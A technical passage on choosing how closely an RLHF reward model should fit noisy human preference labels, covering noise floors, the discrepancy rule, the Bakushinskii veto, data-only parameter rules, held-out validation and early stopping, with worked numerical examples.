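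A discrepancy rule can account for non-attitudes if people answer at random. Those pairs have p = 0.5, which raises the measured disagreement, so the rule makes the reward model fit the labels less closely. But if an irrelevant cue sways everyone the same way, the extra agreement lowers the estimated noise floor, and the reward model fits the labels too closely.

### Which rate could serve as δ?

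The Brier floor, which takes the place of δ here, is half the disagreement rate within one pool of annotators. The measured rates give:

| Labels compared | Agreement rate | Half the disagreement rate | Problem with using it as the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students (Jin and colleagues) | 78% on average | 0.11 | Ties allowed; the dataset's own labels came from GPT-4 |
| Two experts (Lv and colleagues) | 71% | 0.14 | The released labels are majority votes |
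| One person, three days apart (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 0.16 | Only 75 comparisons; ties allowed |
| Researchers and annotators, HH-RLHF | 63% | 0.19 | Two different pools |
| New and original annotators, HH-RLHF (Wu) | 56% | 0.22 | Two different pools |

The experts' rate is the best candidate because it comes from forced choices by a single pool on thousands of pairs. It gives a floor of 0.143 for a reward model trained on the experts' individual labels. A majority vote of three is less noisy, with a floor between 0.07 and 0.14 depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The test–retest rate would suit a reward model for one person, but it leaves out the stable disagreement between people that a shared model has to account for. The figures in the two HH-RLHF rows include differences between the pools as well as noise within them, so each figure overstates the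 average of the two pools' floors.

The candidate floors therefore range from 0.11 to 0.22, on a scale where a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. If the true floor is 0.143 and a developer uses 0.22 from another dataset, the rule could stop training when the model has learned less than a third of what it could learn from the labels. With 0.11, the rule would continue training until the model had fitted roughly as much noise as it would with one unnecessary parameter for every four labels. If every pair had the same choice probability, a floor of 0.22 would correspond to a reward difference of about 0.7, and a floor of 0.11 to a difference of about 2.0.

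## Can the fit be chosen well when the noise level is unknown?

Because estimates of the Brier floor are this far apart, a rule that doesn't need the noise level would be useful. Several such rules exist and often work well, but none works in the worst case.

### The Bakushinskii veto

A. B. Bakushinskii proved in 1984 that, for a truly ill-posed linear problem, no rule that uses only the data converges to the truth for every possible noise. Mathematicians call this result the Bakushinskii veto. Becker proves it in a few lines.

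F(g) is the solution that the rule returns from the data g. If the rule converges, F(g) approaches f whenever g approaches the exact data Af.

1. Exact data are noisy data whose noise happens to be zero, so the rule must recover the truth from them: F(Af) = f for every f.
2. Take unknowns f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on whose exact data approach Af. Each Afⱼ is also a possible noisy measurement of f, and the noise shrinks to zero along the sequence. So F(Afⱼ) approaches f.
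3. By step 1, F(Afⱼ) is simply fⱼ. So fⱼ approaches f.

Two unknowns that produce nearly the same data would therefore have to be nearly equal, which is false in an ill-posed problem. For example, let fⱼ be f plus one unit of the jth pattern. The data for fⱼ and f differ only by the singular value sⱼ, which tends to zero as j grows, while fⱼ stays at distance 1 from f.

In the heated rod example, adding a three-hump pattern of height 1 to the starting temperature changes the temperature 0.1 units of time later by only 0.00014. An observer who finds this ripple may have an exact measurement of a rod that started with the humps, or a slightly noisy measurement of a rod that started without them. The observer can't tell which without knowing the noise level δ. The humps were real if δ is zero, but noise could explain the ripple if δ is 0.00014 or more. With four humps, the ripple is a thousand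 times smaller.

### Finite problems and random noise

The veto applies only when there are infinitely many patterns. If there are finitely many, and no singular value is zero, plain inversion converges without any knowledge of δ, because its error is at most δ divided by the smallest singular value. Reward models have finitely many parameters and labels, so the veto doesn't strictly apply to them. But convergence as the noise vanishes doesn't ensure a small error at a fixed noise level. With singular values 1 and 0.01 and a noise level of 0.05, plain inversion had an error of 5. *Q-curve and area rules for choosing heuristic parameter in Tikhonov regularization* (2018) says that if the smallest squared singular value is above the smallest α in the search, it is generally impossible to tell from the data alone whether a finite problem needs regularization.

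The proof also assumes that an adversary can choose the noise. In step 2, the noise is the difference between the data of two possible truths, which random noise will almost never match. Becker shows that the veto still holds if the noise may follow any distribution with mean zero and bounded variance, because some of those distributions put all their probability on one or two values and can imitate the adversary. But for some fixed distributions, such as Gaussian white noise, a data-only rule does converge on some ill-posed problems.

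Becker's example is a smooth curve measured with noise at many points. The curve barely changes between neighbouring points, so neighbouring measurements differ mainly because of their errors. The difference between two independent errors of variance v has variance 2v, so half the average squared difference between neighbours estimates v. Becker then uses this estimate in a rule that needs the noise level.

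Jahn (2022), in *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems*, extends the result to every ill-posed problem with a compact map A, provided that the noise is white, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction. The noise need not be Gaussian. Jahn's method keeps the first k patterns and ignores the rest, choosing the k that minimizes

(1/sₖ) × √(gₖ² + gₖ₊₁² + … + gₘ²).

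As k grows, the square root falls and 1/sₖ rises, so the minimum balances missed signal against amplified noise. Keeping k at or below m/2 leaves at least half of the components as a sample of the noise. Jahn repeats the search for every m and takes the largest k found. As δ shrinks, the probability that the error exceeds any given size goes to zero.

However, the average squared error may not shrink. In Jahn's counterexample, the truth is zero and each noise component is zero half the time, yet the average squared error grows without limit as δ goes to zero, because rare draws cause enormous errors. White noise also describes preference labels poorly, because their variance, p(1 − p), differs from pair to pair.

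### The L-curve and quasi-optimality

The L-curve is perhaps the best-known rule that uses only the data. It plots the logarithm of the solution's length against the logarithm of the residual for each α. The curve is steep where α is too small, because lowering α further makes the solution much longer while barely improving the fit. It is flat where α is too large, because raising α further worsens the fit while barely shortening the solution. The rule picks the α at the corner where the two parts meet, usually defined as the point of greatest curvature.

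Quasi-optimality, which goes back to Tikhonov, looks for the α at which the solution is most stable. It minimizes

‖α × df_α/dα‖,

which is how fast the solution changes as α changes by a given percentage. If α is too large, the solution still changes quickly because bias is disappearing. If α is too small, it changes quickly because noise is entering. Between the two there is often a range in which it hardly moves.

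The example with singular values 1 and 0.01 and truth (1, 1) shows how both rules behave. The two sets of data are the same as before, and the searches run from α = 0.00001 to α = 1 except in the last row:

| Rule | α for data (1, 0.06) | Second component | α for data (1, −0.04) | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morozov's rule, δ = 0.05 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.031 | −0.01 |
| L-curve | 0.0055 | 0.11 | 0.0034 | −0.11 |
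| Quasi-optimality | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.020 | −0.02 |
| Quasi-optimality, no lower limit on α | 0 | 6.00 | 0 | −4.00 |

With a sensible search range, both rules stay near the prior guess of zero, which is safer here. Without a lower limit on α, quasi-optimality picks plain inversion. Once α is far below the smallest squared singular value, lowering it further no longer changes the solution, so the solution is stable but badly wrong. *Q-curve and area rules for choosing heuristic parameter in Tikhonov regularization* reports that data-only rules often pick the smallest available α in finite problems of this kind. The developer's choice of search range then determines α, as δ would have if it were known.

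Kindermann and Raik (2018), in *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise*, prove that quasi-optimality converges if the noise is irregular enough. Their condition is that some constant C satisfies

α² × (sum of eⱼ²/sⱼ² over patterns with sⱼ² ≥ α) ≤ C × (sum of sⱼ²eⱼ² over patterns with sⱼ² ≤ α)

for every α in the search range. The left side measures noise in patterns that A transmits well, and the right side measures noise in patterns that A nearly erases. There has to be enough noise of the second kind, because that is what makes the solution unstable when α is too small. Noise confined to a single pattern fails the condition, which excludes the example used above to illustrate the veto. White noise passes. In differentiation, where sⱼ² falls like 1/j², even noise whose squared components fall almost as fast as 1/j³ passes.

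The theorem guarantees convergence but not, in general, the best rate. To guarantee that rate, Kindermann and Raik also need to assume that the truth's components are not too unevenly spread across the patterns.

The L-curve has weaker theoretical support. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) cites proofs that in certain cases the L-curve's solutions don't converge to the truth as the noise vanishes, and notes that some problems produce a curve with no corner. Kindermann and Raik (2019), in *A simplified L-curve method as error estimator*, found that only one factor in the curvature formula can become large, and built from it a simpler rule that minimizes how fast the squared length of the solution changes with ln α. The proof that this rule converges assumes a noise condition of the same general type and doesn't cover the original L-curve. The rule's convergence rate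 stops improving at ν = 1, as with Morozov's rule.

Preference data could easily fail these conditions. If annotators consistently favour longer answers regardless of quality, the resulting error varies smoothly from one answer to the next and looks like signal. A rule that detects noise by the instability it causes will miss this error.

### Estimating the noise from repeats

Engineers often measure the same quantity several times and average the results. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*, show that this also avoids the veto, because the spread of the repeats gives an estimate of the noise level. The repeats must be independent, come from the same distribution, be correct on average and have finite variance. The method requires no other knowledge of the distribution.

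Given n measurements g₁, …, gₙ with average ḡ, the estimated noise level of the average is

δ ≈ √[(‖g₁ − ḡ‖² + … + ‖gₙ − ḡ‖²) / (n(n − 1))].

One then applies Morozov's rule to ḡ, with this estimate as δ and a safety factor of 1. In the example with singular values 1 and 0.1, suppose four measurements give exactly 1 for the first component and 0.06, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.10 for the second. The second component averages 0.11, and the formula gives a noise level of 0.021. The rule then gives 0.89 for the second component of the solution, whose true value is 1.

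As n grows, the probability of an error above any given size tends to zero. For truths that are not too smooth, the error also shrinks almost as fast as the classical best rate, with 1/√n in place of δ. The average squared error can again fail to converge. Harrach and colleagues construct a case in which, with probability at least 1/10ⁿ, all n errors are large and in the same direction. The rule then pushes α below 1/100ⁿ, and the noise amplification grows faster than the probability shrinks. They suggest an emergency stop that prevents α from falling much below 1/n.

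Repeats can also show which parts of the data are noisiest. Jahn (2021), in *Increasing the relative smoothness of stochastically sampled data*, estimates a separate variance for each component and gives noisier components less weight before applying the discrepancy rule. With spectral cut-off, the method comes close to the best rate achievable for the actual noise, which is better than the worst-case rate. It needs more repeats than the number of components whose variances it estimates.

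### What repeated labels would supply

The sample variance of the two labels, averaged over many double-labelled pairs, is half the disagreement rate, which is the earlier estimate of the Brier floor. Estimating the floor from double labels is therefore the preference version of estimating δ from repeated measurements.

The convergence theorem doesn't carry over, because Harrach and colleagues repeat the whole measurement n times, which here would mean labelling every pair n times. If p = 0.8, the observed frequency for a pair has a standard deviation of 0.28 with two labels, 0.08 with 25 and 0.04 with 100. Adding new pairs, the usual way to enlarge a preference dataset, doesn't reduce this error. Labelling a sample of pairs twice provides a threshold for the rule, but no guarantee about the rewards it selects.

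A small sample of double labels can also lead to the overfitting that the emergency stop is meant to limit. If the true disagreement rate is 27%, there is a 4% chance that the labels agree on all of ten double-labelled pairs. The estimated floor would then be zero, and the rule would keep weakening the regularization until the model fitted every label or the search ended. A lower limit on α, or an upper limit on training steps, prevents this.

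When each pair has only one label, a developer could treat two very similar pairs as repeats, as Becker's method of comparing neighbours suggests. Half the expected disagreement rate then serves as an estimate of the average of their two Brier floors, but it is too high by (p₁ − p₂)²/2, where p₁ and p₂ are the pairs' choice probabilities. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the error is 0.02. Because the estimate can only be too high on average, it would make the model fit the labels too loosely. The developer would also need a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the reward model, and small changes in wording can reverse a preference.

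Repeated labels miss any bias that all annotators share. They also can't show how large a reward difference is, however many there are.

### Reliability and reward enter as a product

If an annotator's reliability λ multiplies the reward difference Δ, the chance of choosing the better answer is σ(λΔ). An annotator with λ = 1 facing a difference of 1 chooses the better answer 73% of the time, and so does one with λ = 0.5 facing a difference of 2. Two independent labels agree 61% of the time in both cases. Doubling all the rewards and halving the reliability changes no probability, so the change can't be detected from any number of labels.

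In Morozov's setting, noise is added to the signal, and repeating the measurement separates the two. With human preferences, the data depend only on the product of the noise level and the signal, so repeating the measurement only gives a more precise estimate of that product.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows that the relative reliability of several annotators can be estimated jointly from their comparisons, even when their actual reliabilities are unknown. If two annotators with the same underlying preferences choose the better answer of the same pair 73% and 88% of the time, the log-odds are 1 and 2, so the second annotator is twice as reliable. Their actual reliabilities could be 1 and 2 or 10 and 20, and only a known reward difference between the answers would determine which.

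The same ambiguity appears when one tries to infer players' rewards from their choices in a game. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. They resolve the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. When they set this size wrong by factors from 0.1 to 10 in a simulation, the estimated noise was wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the reward parameters stayed accurate. Fixing the size is a convention, like requiring the rewards to average zero, so we learn nothing about the annotators from it.

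### Reward, attention and defaults

The ambiguity is worse if reliability differs between pairs. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers annotators who have limited time and miss some differences more easily than others. The log-odds of choosing the first answer in a pair are

ln[p/(1 − p)] = c + λΔ.

Here λ is the attention the pair receives, and the default c is any tendency to choose one answer regardless of the reward, for example because it comes first or has a familiar format. Both may vary from pair to pair.

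Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three quantities. The proof takes any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Pick whatever rewards and non-negative attention values you like, and set each pair's default to

c = ln[p/(1 − p)] − λΔ.

The formula then reproduces every probability exactly. Suppose that annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73%, and A to C 88%, so the log-odds are 1, 1 and 2. All of the following explanations fit perfectly:

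| Rewards of A, B, C | Attention on A–B, B–C, A–C | Defaults on A–B, B–C, A–C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 11, 1, 0 | 0.1, 1, 0.18 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4 |

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, only the scale of the rewards is unknown, as in the first two rows. If attention varies, the rewards' relative sizes are unknown too, because any rewards that rank each compared pair as the majority does will fit. With unrestricted defaults, even the ranking is unknown. A larger model or more labels wouldn't help, because each label depends on the three quantities only through the sum c + λΔ. A Bayesian prior would favour one explanation over the others, but that choice would come from the prior, not the labels.

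A 50–50 split among annotators can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that annotators rarely notice. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model assigns both a reward difference of zero.

Separating the two requires information beyond the labels. Xing tests response times on an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference in every trial. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference but only 0.0001 bits about its size, whereas the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This suggests that response times may help identify pairs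 that are hard because they are close, but it doesn't show that they would reveal hidden flaws. An annotator who never notices a factual error has no reason to spend a different amount of time on that pair than on a real tie.

### Choosing a fit that predicts choices

A developer can still predict choices well. Xing notes that a general preference model can estimate the observed choice probabilities even when the rewards behind them can't be recovered. The Brier floor depends only on those probabilities, and the Brier loss depends only on the labels and the model's predictions. Both stay the same if all the rewards double and reliability halves, so neither the discrepancy rule nor a check against held-out labels requires the true scale.

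Choosing α from the residual also compensates for a change in the reward's scale. With a penalty of (α/2)d², if a change of units doubles every reward difference, α must be one quarter as large to give the same predictions. A rule based on the residual makes this adjustment, whereas a fixed α would give different predictions in the two units. The scale matters again when the developer trains the policy, because the reward enters through the factor e^(r/β).

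Good prediction requires a model that can represent the choice probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model can fail to do so when annotators pay uneven attention across pairs. In an example from Xing, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B and A to C by the same small margin, but B to C by a margin five times as large in log-odds. The majority is correct on every pair. If the small margin is 0.4, annotators choose A over B 60% of the time. With unlimited labels spread equally over the three pairs, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore ranks B first and predicts that annotators will choose A over B only 47% of the time.

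All three predicted probabilities in this example are off by about 0.13, so the Brier loss stays 0.017 above the floor even with perfect data. If a developer applied the discrepancy rule with an accurate floor, a model with only these three rewards would never reach the threshold. A more flexible model might reach it with finite data, but only by fitting noise to make up for the error.

The misfit seems to be much smaller in practice, at least in aggregate. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. The votes contained more cycles than chance would produce (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores could fit them fully. After allowing for sampling noise, the best set of scores lost about 0.0013 bits per vote, or 0.0009 nats. That is about a tenth of the loss from an error of 0.05 in every probability in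 the earlier example with p = 0.839. The votes combine many people and prompts, so the cycles may have causes other than attention. Combining them could also hide larger misfits on individual prompts, which matter because a reward model has to score answers to individual prompts.

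## Is held-out data enough to choose the fit?

Most developers choose the fit without estimating the noise floor. They set some preference labels aside, train the reward model on the rest, and keep the version that best predicts the held-out labels. The weakness of this method is that policy training then uses the reward model on answers unlike those in the held-out pairs.

### One pass, sometimes two

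Reward models tend to overfit if they train for more than one epoch, or pass over the labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports this problem and also a case of overfitting within a single epoch. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in one pass because each answer took part in up to eight separate updates. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt into one update stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy and loss on validation data.

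Lambert still calls one epoch the most common practice, but a second epoch can help. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with various settings and tested how often each picked the correct answer out of four. They list the best run for each combination of starting model and training data. Eight of these 18 runs used two epochs. The test mostly measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the second epoch improved the predicted probabilities.

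Small reward models can train for much longer. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) trains reward models for a driving game and simulated control tasks for up to 5,000 epochs. It stops training after 50 epochs without improvement and keeps the best checkpoint.

Explicit penalties on reward size, such as the one in the 2017 work on video clips, are harder to find in current guides for language models. Lambert notes that no change to the Bradley–Terry loss has become standard. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss that required a larger reward difference where annotators reported a stronger preference. This pushes rewards further apart, the opposite of what a size penalty does. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

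### Why the noise floor cancels

On fresh labels, the expected Brier loss is the noise floor plus the average of (q − p)², where q is the predicted probability and p is the true one. The floor is the same for every candidate model, so it cancels when a developer subtracts one candidate's loss from another's. Cross-entropy also has a noise floor that cancels in this way.

Much of the random fluctuation cancels too, because both candidates face the same labels. For a label y, the difference between their losses is

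(q₁ − y)² − (q₂ − y)² = (q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 2y),

which has a standard deviation of 2|q₁ − q₂|√(p(1 − p)). Suppose that every pair has p = 0.839, and that one candidate is exactly right while the other is off by 0.05 everywhere. The expected difference in loss is 0.0025. With 1,000 held-out labels, its standard deviation is 0.0012, compared with about 0.008 for either loss alone. In the earlier calculation, spending 1,000 second labels on an estimate of the floor left an error of 0.007.

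Very small held-out sets are less useful. With 200 labels, the standard deviation rises to 0.0026, as large as the difference being measured. Measuring accuracy instead wouldn't help, because both candidates give the higher score to the same answer in every pair.

The noise floor cancels out only if the noise in the held-out labels is independent of the noise in the training labels. If an annotator ranks nine answers and badly misjudges one, up to eight comparisons may be wrong. If these are split between the training and held-out sets, a model that learns the mistake will predict the held-out labels better. All comparisons from one ranking therefore belong on the same side of the split.

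How the data is split also determines which disagreements count as noise. OpenAI's researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels they had trained on. Learning one person's habits may raise a model's score when random prompts are held out, but lowers it when whole annotators are.

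### Cross-validation without a separate set

Held-out labels can't be used to train the model. Cross-validation reduces this waste by splitting the data into several parts and holding out each in turn, but it requires fitting the model once per part. In the extreme version, each part contains a single observation.

Kernel regression and other linear methods need no refitting for this. The error on a left-out observation equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is how strongly the fitted value at observation i responds to that observation. The values of hᵢ add up to the effective dimension N(α). Generalized cross-validation, which Grace Wahba and others developed in the 1970s, replaces each hᵢ with the average, N(α)/n, and picks the α that minimizes

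average squared residual / (1 − N(α)/n)².

A flexible fit has a small residual partly because it has fitted some of the noise, and the denominator corrects for this. In the earlier example with 10,000 labels and 1,000 parameters, the Brier loss was 0.122 on the training labels and 0.149 on fresh labels. Dividing 0.122 by (1 − 0.1)² gives about 0.15, and this calculation doesn't require knowing the noise floor.

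The correction is harder to apply to a large reward model. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression, and a language model whose features change during training has no fixed effective dimension. If the model fits every label exactly, the residual and the denominator can both reach zero. Generalized cross-validation, like other rules that use only the data, fails for some worst-case noise, and it can choose the wrong fit when comparisons are correlated.

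### What a good stopping time achieves

Developers often use held-out labels to decide when to stop training. Wu and colleagues prove that in logistic regression with more parameters than labels, a well-chosen stopping time makes the calibration error go to zero as the number of labels grows, for every problem that meets their assumptions. They define this error as the average of (q − p)², which is the amount by which the expected Brier loss exceeds its minimum.

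If gradient descent instead runs to convergence, it pushes the predicted probabilities to 0 or 1, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. For a pair with p = 0.839, even the better prediction, 1, is off by 0.161, which adds 0.026 to the expected Brier loss.

The stopping time in their sharper theorem is in effect a discrepancy rule. Gradient descent stops at the first step where its training loss is no larger than the true weights' loss on the same labels. Until then, the learned weights are never further from the true weights than they were at the start, so they can't grow without limit.

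No developer can compute this target, because it requires the true weights. An estimate of the noise floor is only a rough substitute, because the loss of the true weights varies from one set of labels to the next, and the theorem doesn't cover such an estimate. Wu and colleagues present the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, and held-out labels are one way to tune it. If the developer saves the weights at every step, the theorem's stopping point is among the candidates, and choosing with a large enough held-out set will give one that is nearly as good or better.

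If preferences don't follow the logistic model, one version of the loss guarantee still holds relative to the best logistic fit, but the calibration guarantee may fail.

### After the first step

Zhu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of why brief training works. If each option has its own reward and all the rewards start equal, then after one gradient step each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses.

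In the paper's example with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, suppose the first option beats the second in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with the third. Fitting the labels fully puts the third option infinitely far ahead. One gradient step from equal rewards instead ranks the options by net wins, which are 461 for the first, 1 for the third and −462 for the second, so the best option ranks first.

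One step can also give the wrong order. An option that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons has 100 net wins, so it scores higher than one that wins all 50 of its comparisons. In most preference data for language models, each answer appears only once and has a net score of +1 or −1. The result then depends on how the network shares features between answers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

To make longer training safe, Zhu and colleagues propose Iterative Data Smoothing, which updates the labels along with the model. Each epoch has two steps:

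1. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the current labels.
2. Replace each label y with (1 − γ)y + γq, where q is the model's new prediction and γ sets how fast the labels change.

With a weight of γ = 0.7 on the model's prediction, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. If a comparison is rare in the data, its reward difference barely changes while its labels move toward 50%, so the model doesn't become confident. If the comparison is common, the reward difference adjusts to the observed frequency before the labels have changed much.

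The method still needs a stopping time. For a single pair of options, Zhu and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version has only one resting point, where both options get the same reward and the labels are 50%, so the learned preference is lost. Their theorem guarantees a good fit only while γ times the training time is small. Their language-model experiments used γ = 0.7, which puts the product outside that range after one epoch.

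In those experiments, a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human preferences and relabelled HH-RLHF comparisons. With ordinary training, reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. As measured by the 6-billion-parameter model, policies trained on the ordinary reward models got worse after a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed ones kept improving.

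Both methods used the reward model with the lowest validation loss. Zhu and colleagues also found that restoring the best checkpoint after each epoch helped, and this alone makes a rise in the loss less likely. The results therefore support combining smoothing with held-out selection, but they don't show that smoothing can replace it.

### Answers that nobody compared

Held-out loss measures only weak error, which here is the error in predicted choices on pairs like those in the data. A low held-out loss doesn't guarantee a small strong error, which here is the error in the rewards themselves. Tan and Syrgkanis make the same point about cross-validation in inverse problems.

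An error in the reward can barely change the held-out loss and still have a large effect on the trained policy. Reward differences of 5 and 7 imply choice probabilities of 99.3% and 99.9%, so mistaking one for the other adds only about 0.00003 to the Brier loss. With β = 1, the same mistake changes the policy's odds between the two answers by a factor of e², or about 7. If annotators never compared answers similar to a given one, an error in its reward may not affect the held-out loss at all.

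How much a reward model's benchmark score matters depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers sampled from one language model. The quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores. The researchers then trained a policy by reinforcement learning with each of 17 reward models. Here a higher score made little difference once the reward model was reasonably good. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, because they had started from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

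Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model, which ranks every answer correctly, can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly. The speed also depends on the reward variance, which is how much the reward differs among the answers the policy is likely to give. If these answers all score nearly the same, the policy receives almost no signal about which are better. As the variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

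To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. An existing reward model served as the ground truth. They made a sixth model by squeezing the ground-truth rewards together without changing their order. All rewards were on a common scale:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
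|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of policy training, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on dataset answers. Policies trained with the squeezed model improved more slowly than those trained with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the learned reward models raised ground-truth reward more than training with the ground truth did. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the ground truth and could reverse.

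These results are stronger evidence against choosing the fit by accuracy than against choosing it by held-out loss. Cross-entropy depends on the size of the reward differences, so it can detect a model whose predictions are too close to 50%. But changing the loss won't solve another problem shown in the table. Of the five trained models, a developer who went by accuracy on dataset answers would pick the one trained on none of the policy's answers, which was the least accurate of the five on the answers the policy gives.

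Held-out pairs should therefore come from the policy that the developer is about to train. Even these pairs become less relevant as training changes the policy. One way to refresh the data is to collect comparisons on answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's researchers did for some of their comparisons. Without new labels, the developer may not notice that the answers are getting worse, because reward scores may keep rising even on validation prompts, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* points out.

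Validation loss can also be too strict. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), language models trained on 5,000 example answers reached their lowest validation loss by about two epochs. By eight epochs the loss was 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks, yet an automated judge rated the answers at least as good as the earlier ones. OpenAI's researchers had seen the same pattern in 2022 and trained their supervised models for 16 epochs. But a judge that rates only written answers can miss overconfidence in the model's probabilities. Overconfidence is more harmful in a reward model, because the size of the rewards affects the policy through e^(r/β).

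### Would a discrepancy rule do better?

The same objection applies to a discrepancy rule, because it also measures prediction error, and only on the training pairs. It therefore provides no more information about answers that nobody compared. Tan and Syrgkanis need a source condition to infer strong error from weak error, and nobody has shown that human preferences satisfy one.

The discrepancy rule is usefully cautious because it picks the strongest regularization that passes its test. Held-out selection picks the regularization with the lowest held-out loss, even if a much stronger one predicts almost as well. But a developer can be equally cautious without knowing the noise floor, by choosing the strongest regularization whose held-out loss is within one standard error of the best.

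The discrepancy rule has a clearer advantage when retraining takes a lot of compute. With early stopping, one run produces all the candidates, so held-out selection takes little extra compute. A penalty on reward size needs a new run for each α, and five-fold cross-validation multiplies the number of runs by five. Under the discrepancy rule, the developer can stop at the first setting that passes, without training the weaker ones.

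The discrepancy rule could also help when labels are scarce, if the floor is already known, for instance from earlier work with the same annotators and similar pairs. With 2,000 labels, holding out 400 leaves 1,600 for training, which increases the error from absorbed noise by about a quarter. The discrepancy rule doesn't need held-out labels, so the reward model can train on all 2,000.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the pairs. If every pair has p = 0.839, the loss of the true probabilities on 2,000 labels has a standard deviation of 0.0056, so the threshold is imprecise even when the floor is known exactly. On the 400 held-out labels, the difference in loss between a perfect model and one that is off by 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.0018. If the pairs are a mixture of coin flips and near-certain choices, the loss of the true probabilities hardly varies, and the discrepancy rule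 becomes much more precise.

Developers who select on held-out loss still benefit from knowing the floor, because they can subtract it to see how much error remains. If the held-out Brier loss is 0.160 and the floor is 0.143, the remaining squared error is 0.017, which is a typical error of 0.13 in the predicted probabilities. More labels or a better model could reduce that error. If the held-out loss is well below the floor, either the estimated floor is wrong or information about the held-out labels has leaked into training.

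## What if some annotators are noisier than others?

Suppose two equal-sized groups of annotators label pairs of answers in which one is clearly better. Everyone means to choose the better answer, but careful annotators record the wrong one 10% of the time and careless ones 40%. The noise floor for these labels depends on whether the reward model's input identifies the annotator.

Suppose a careful and a careless annotator each give half the labels. A model that is told which annotator gave each label can predict 90% for the careful one and 60% for the careless one. Its Brier floor is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4, which is 0.165. A standard reward model gets only the two answers, so its best prediction is 75% for every label, and its floor is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875.

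Repeated labels can yield either number, depending on who gives the second label. If annotators judge the same pairs again, careful ones contradict themselves 18% of the time and careless ones 48%. The average is 33%, and half of that is 0.165. If a random annotator gives the second label, the two labels disagree 37.5% of the time, and half of that is 0.1875.

A developer who retests annotators and applies the result to a standard reward model will therefore fit too closely. The model will fit about as much noise as it would with one unnecessary parameter for every eight labels. A developer makes the opposite mistake by using a threshold of 0.1875 for a model that takes annotator identity as input. Training can then stop while the model still predicts 75% for everyone, which is 15 percentage points off for both groups.

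Even when a model is given the annotators' identities, a threshold of 0.165 can be misleading because it limits only the average loss. The model might have a Brier loss of 0.12 on the careful labels, where the floor is 0.09, and 0.21 on the careless ones, where the floor is 0.24. Its average would be exactly 0.165, even though it had missed signal in the careful labels and fitted noise in the careless ones.

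### When nobody makes a mistake

Suppose half of the annotators always prefer the shorter answer and the other half always prefer the longer one. Each annotator is perfectly consistent, so retesting them would show no noise. But two randomly chosen annotators disagree half the time, so the pooled floor is 0.25, the same as for coin flips.

| | Flip rates of 10% and 40% | Fixed opposite tastes |
|---|---|---|
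| Agreement of one person with themselves | 67% | 100% |
| Agreement of two random people | 62.5% | 50% |
| Brier floor if the model knows who labelled | 0.165 | 0 |
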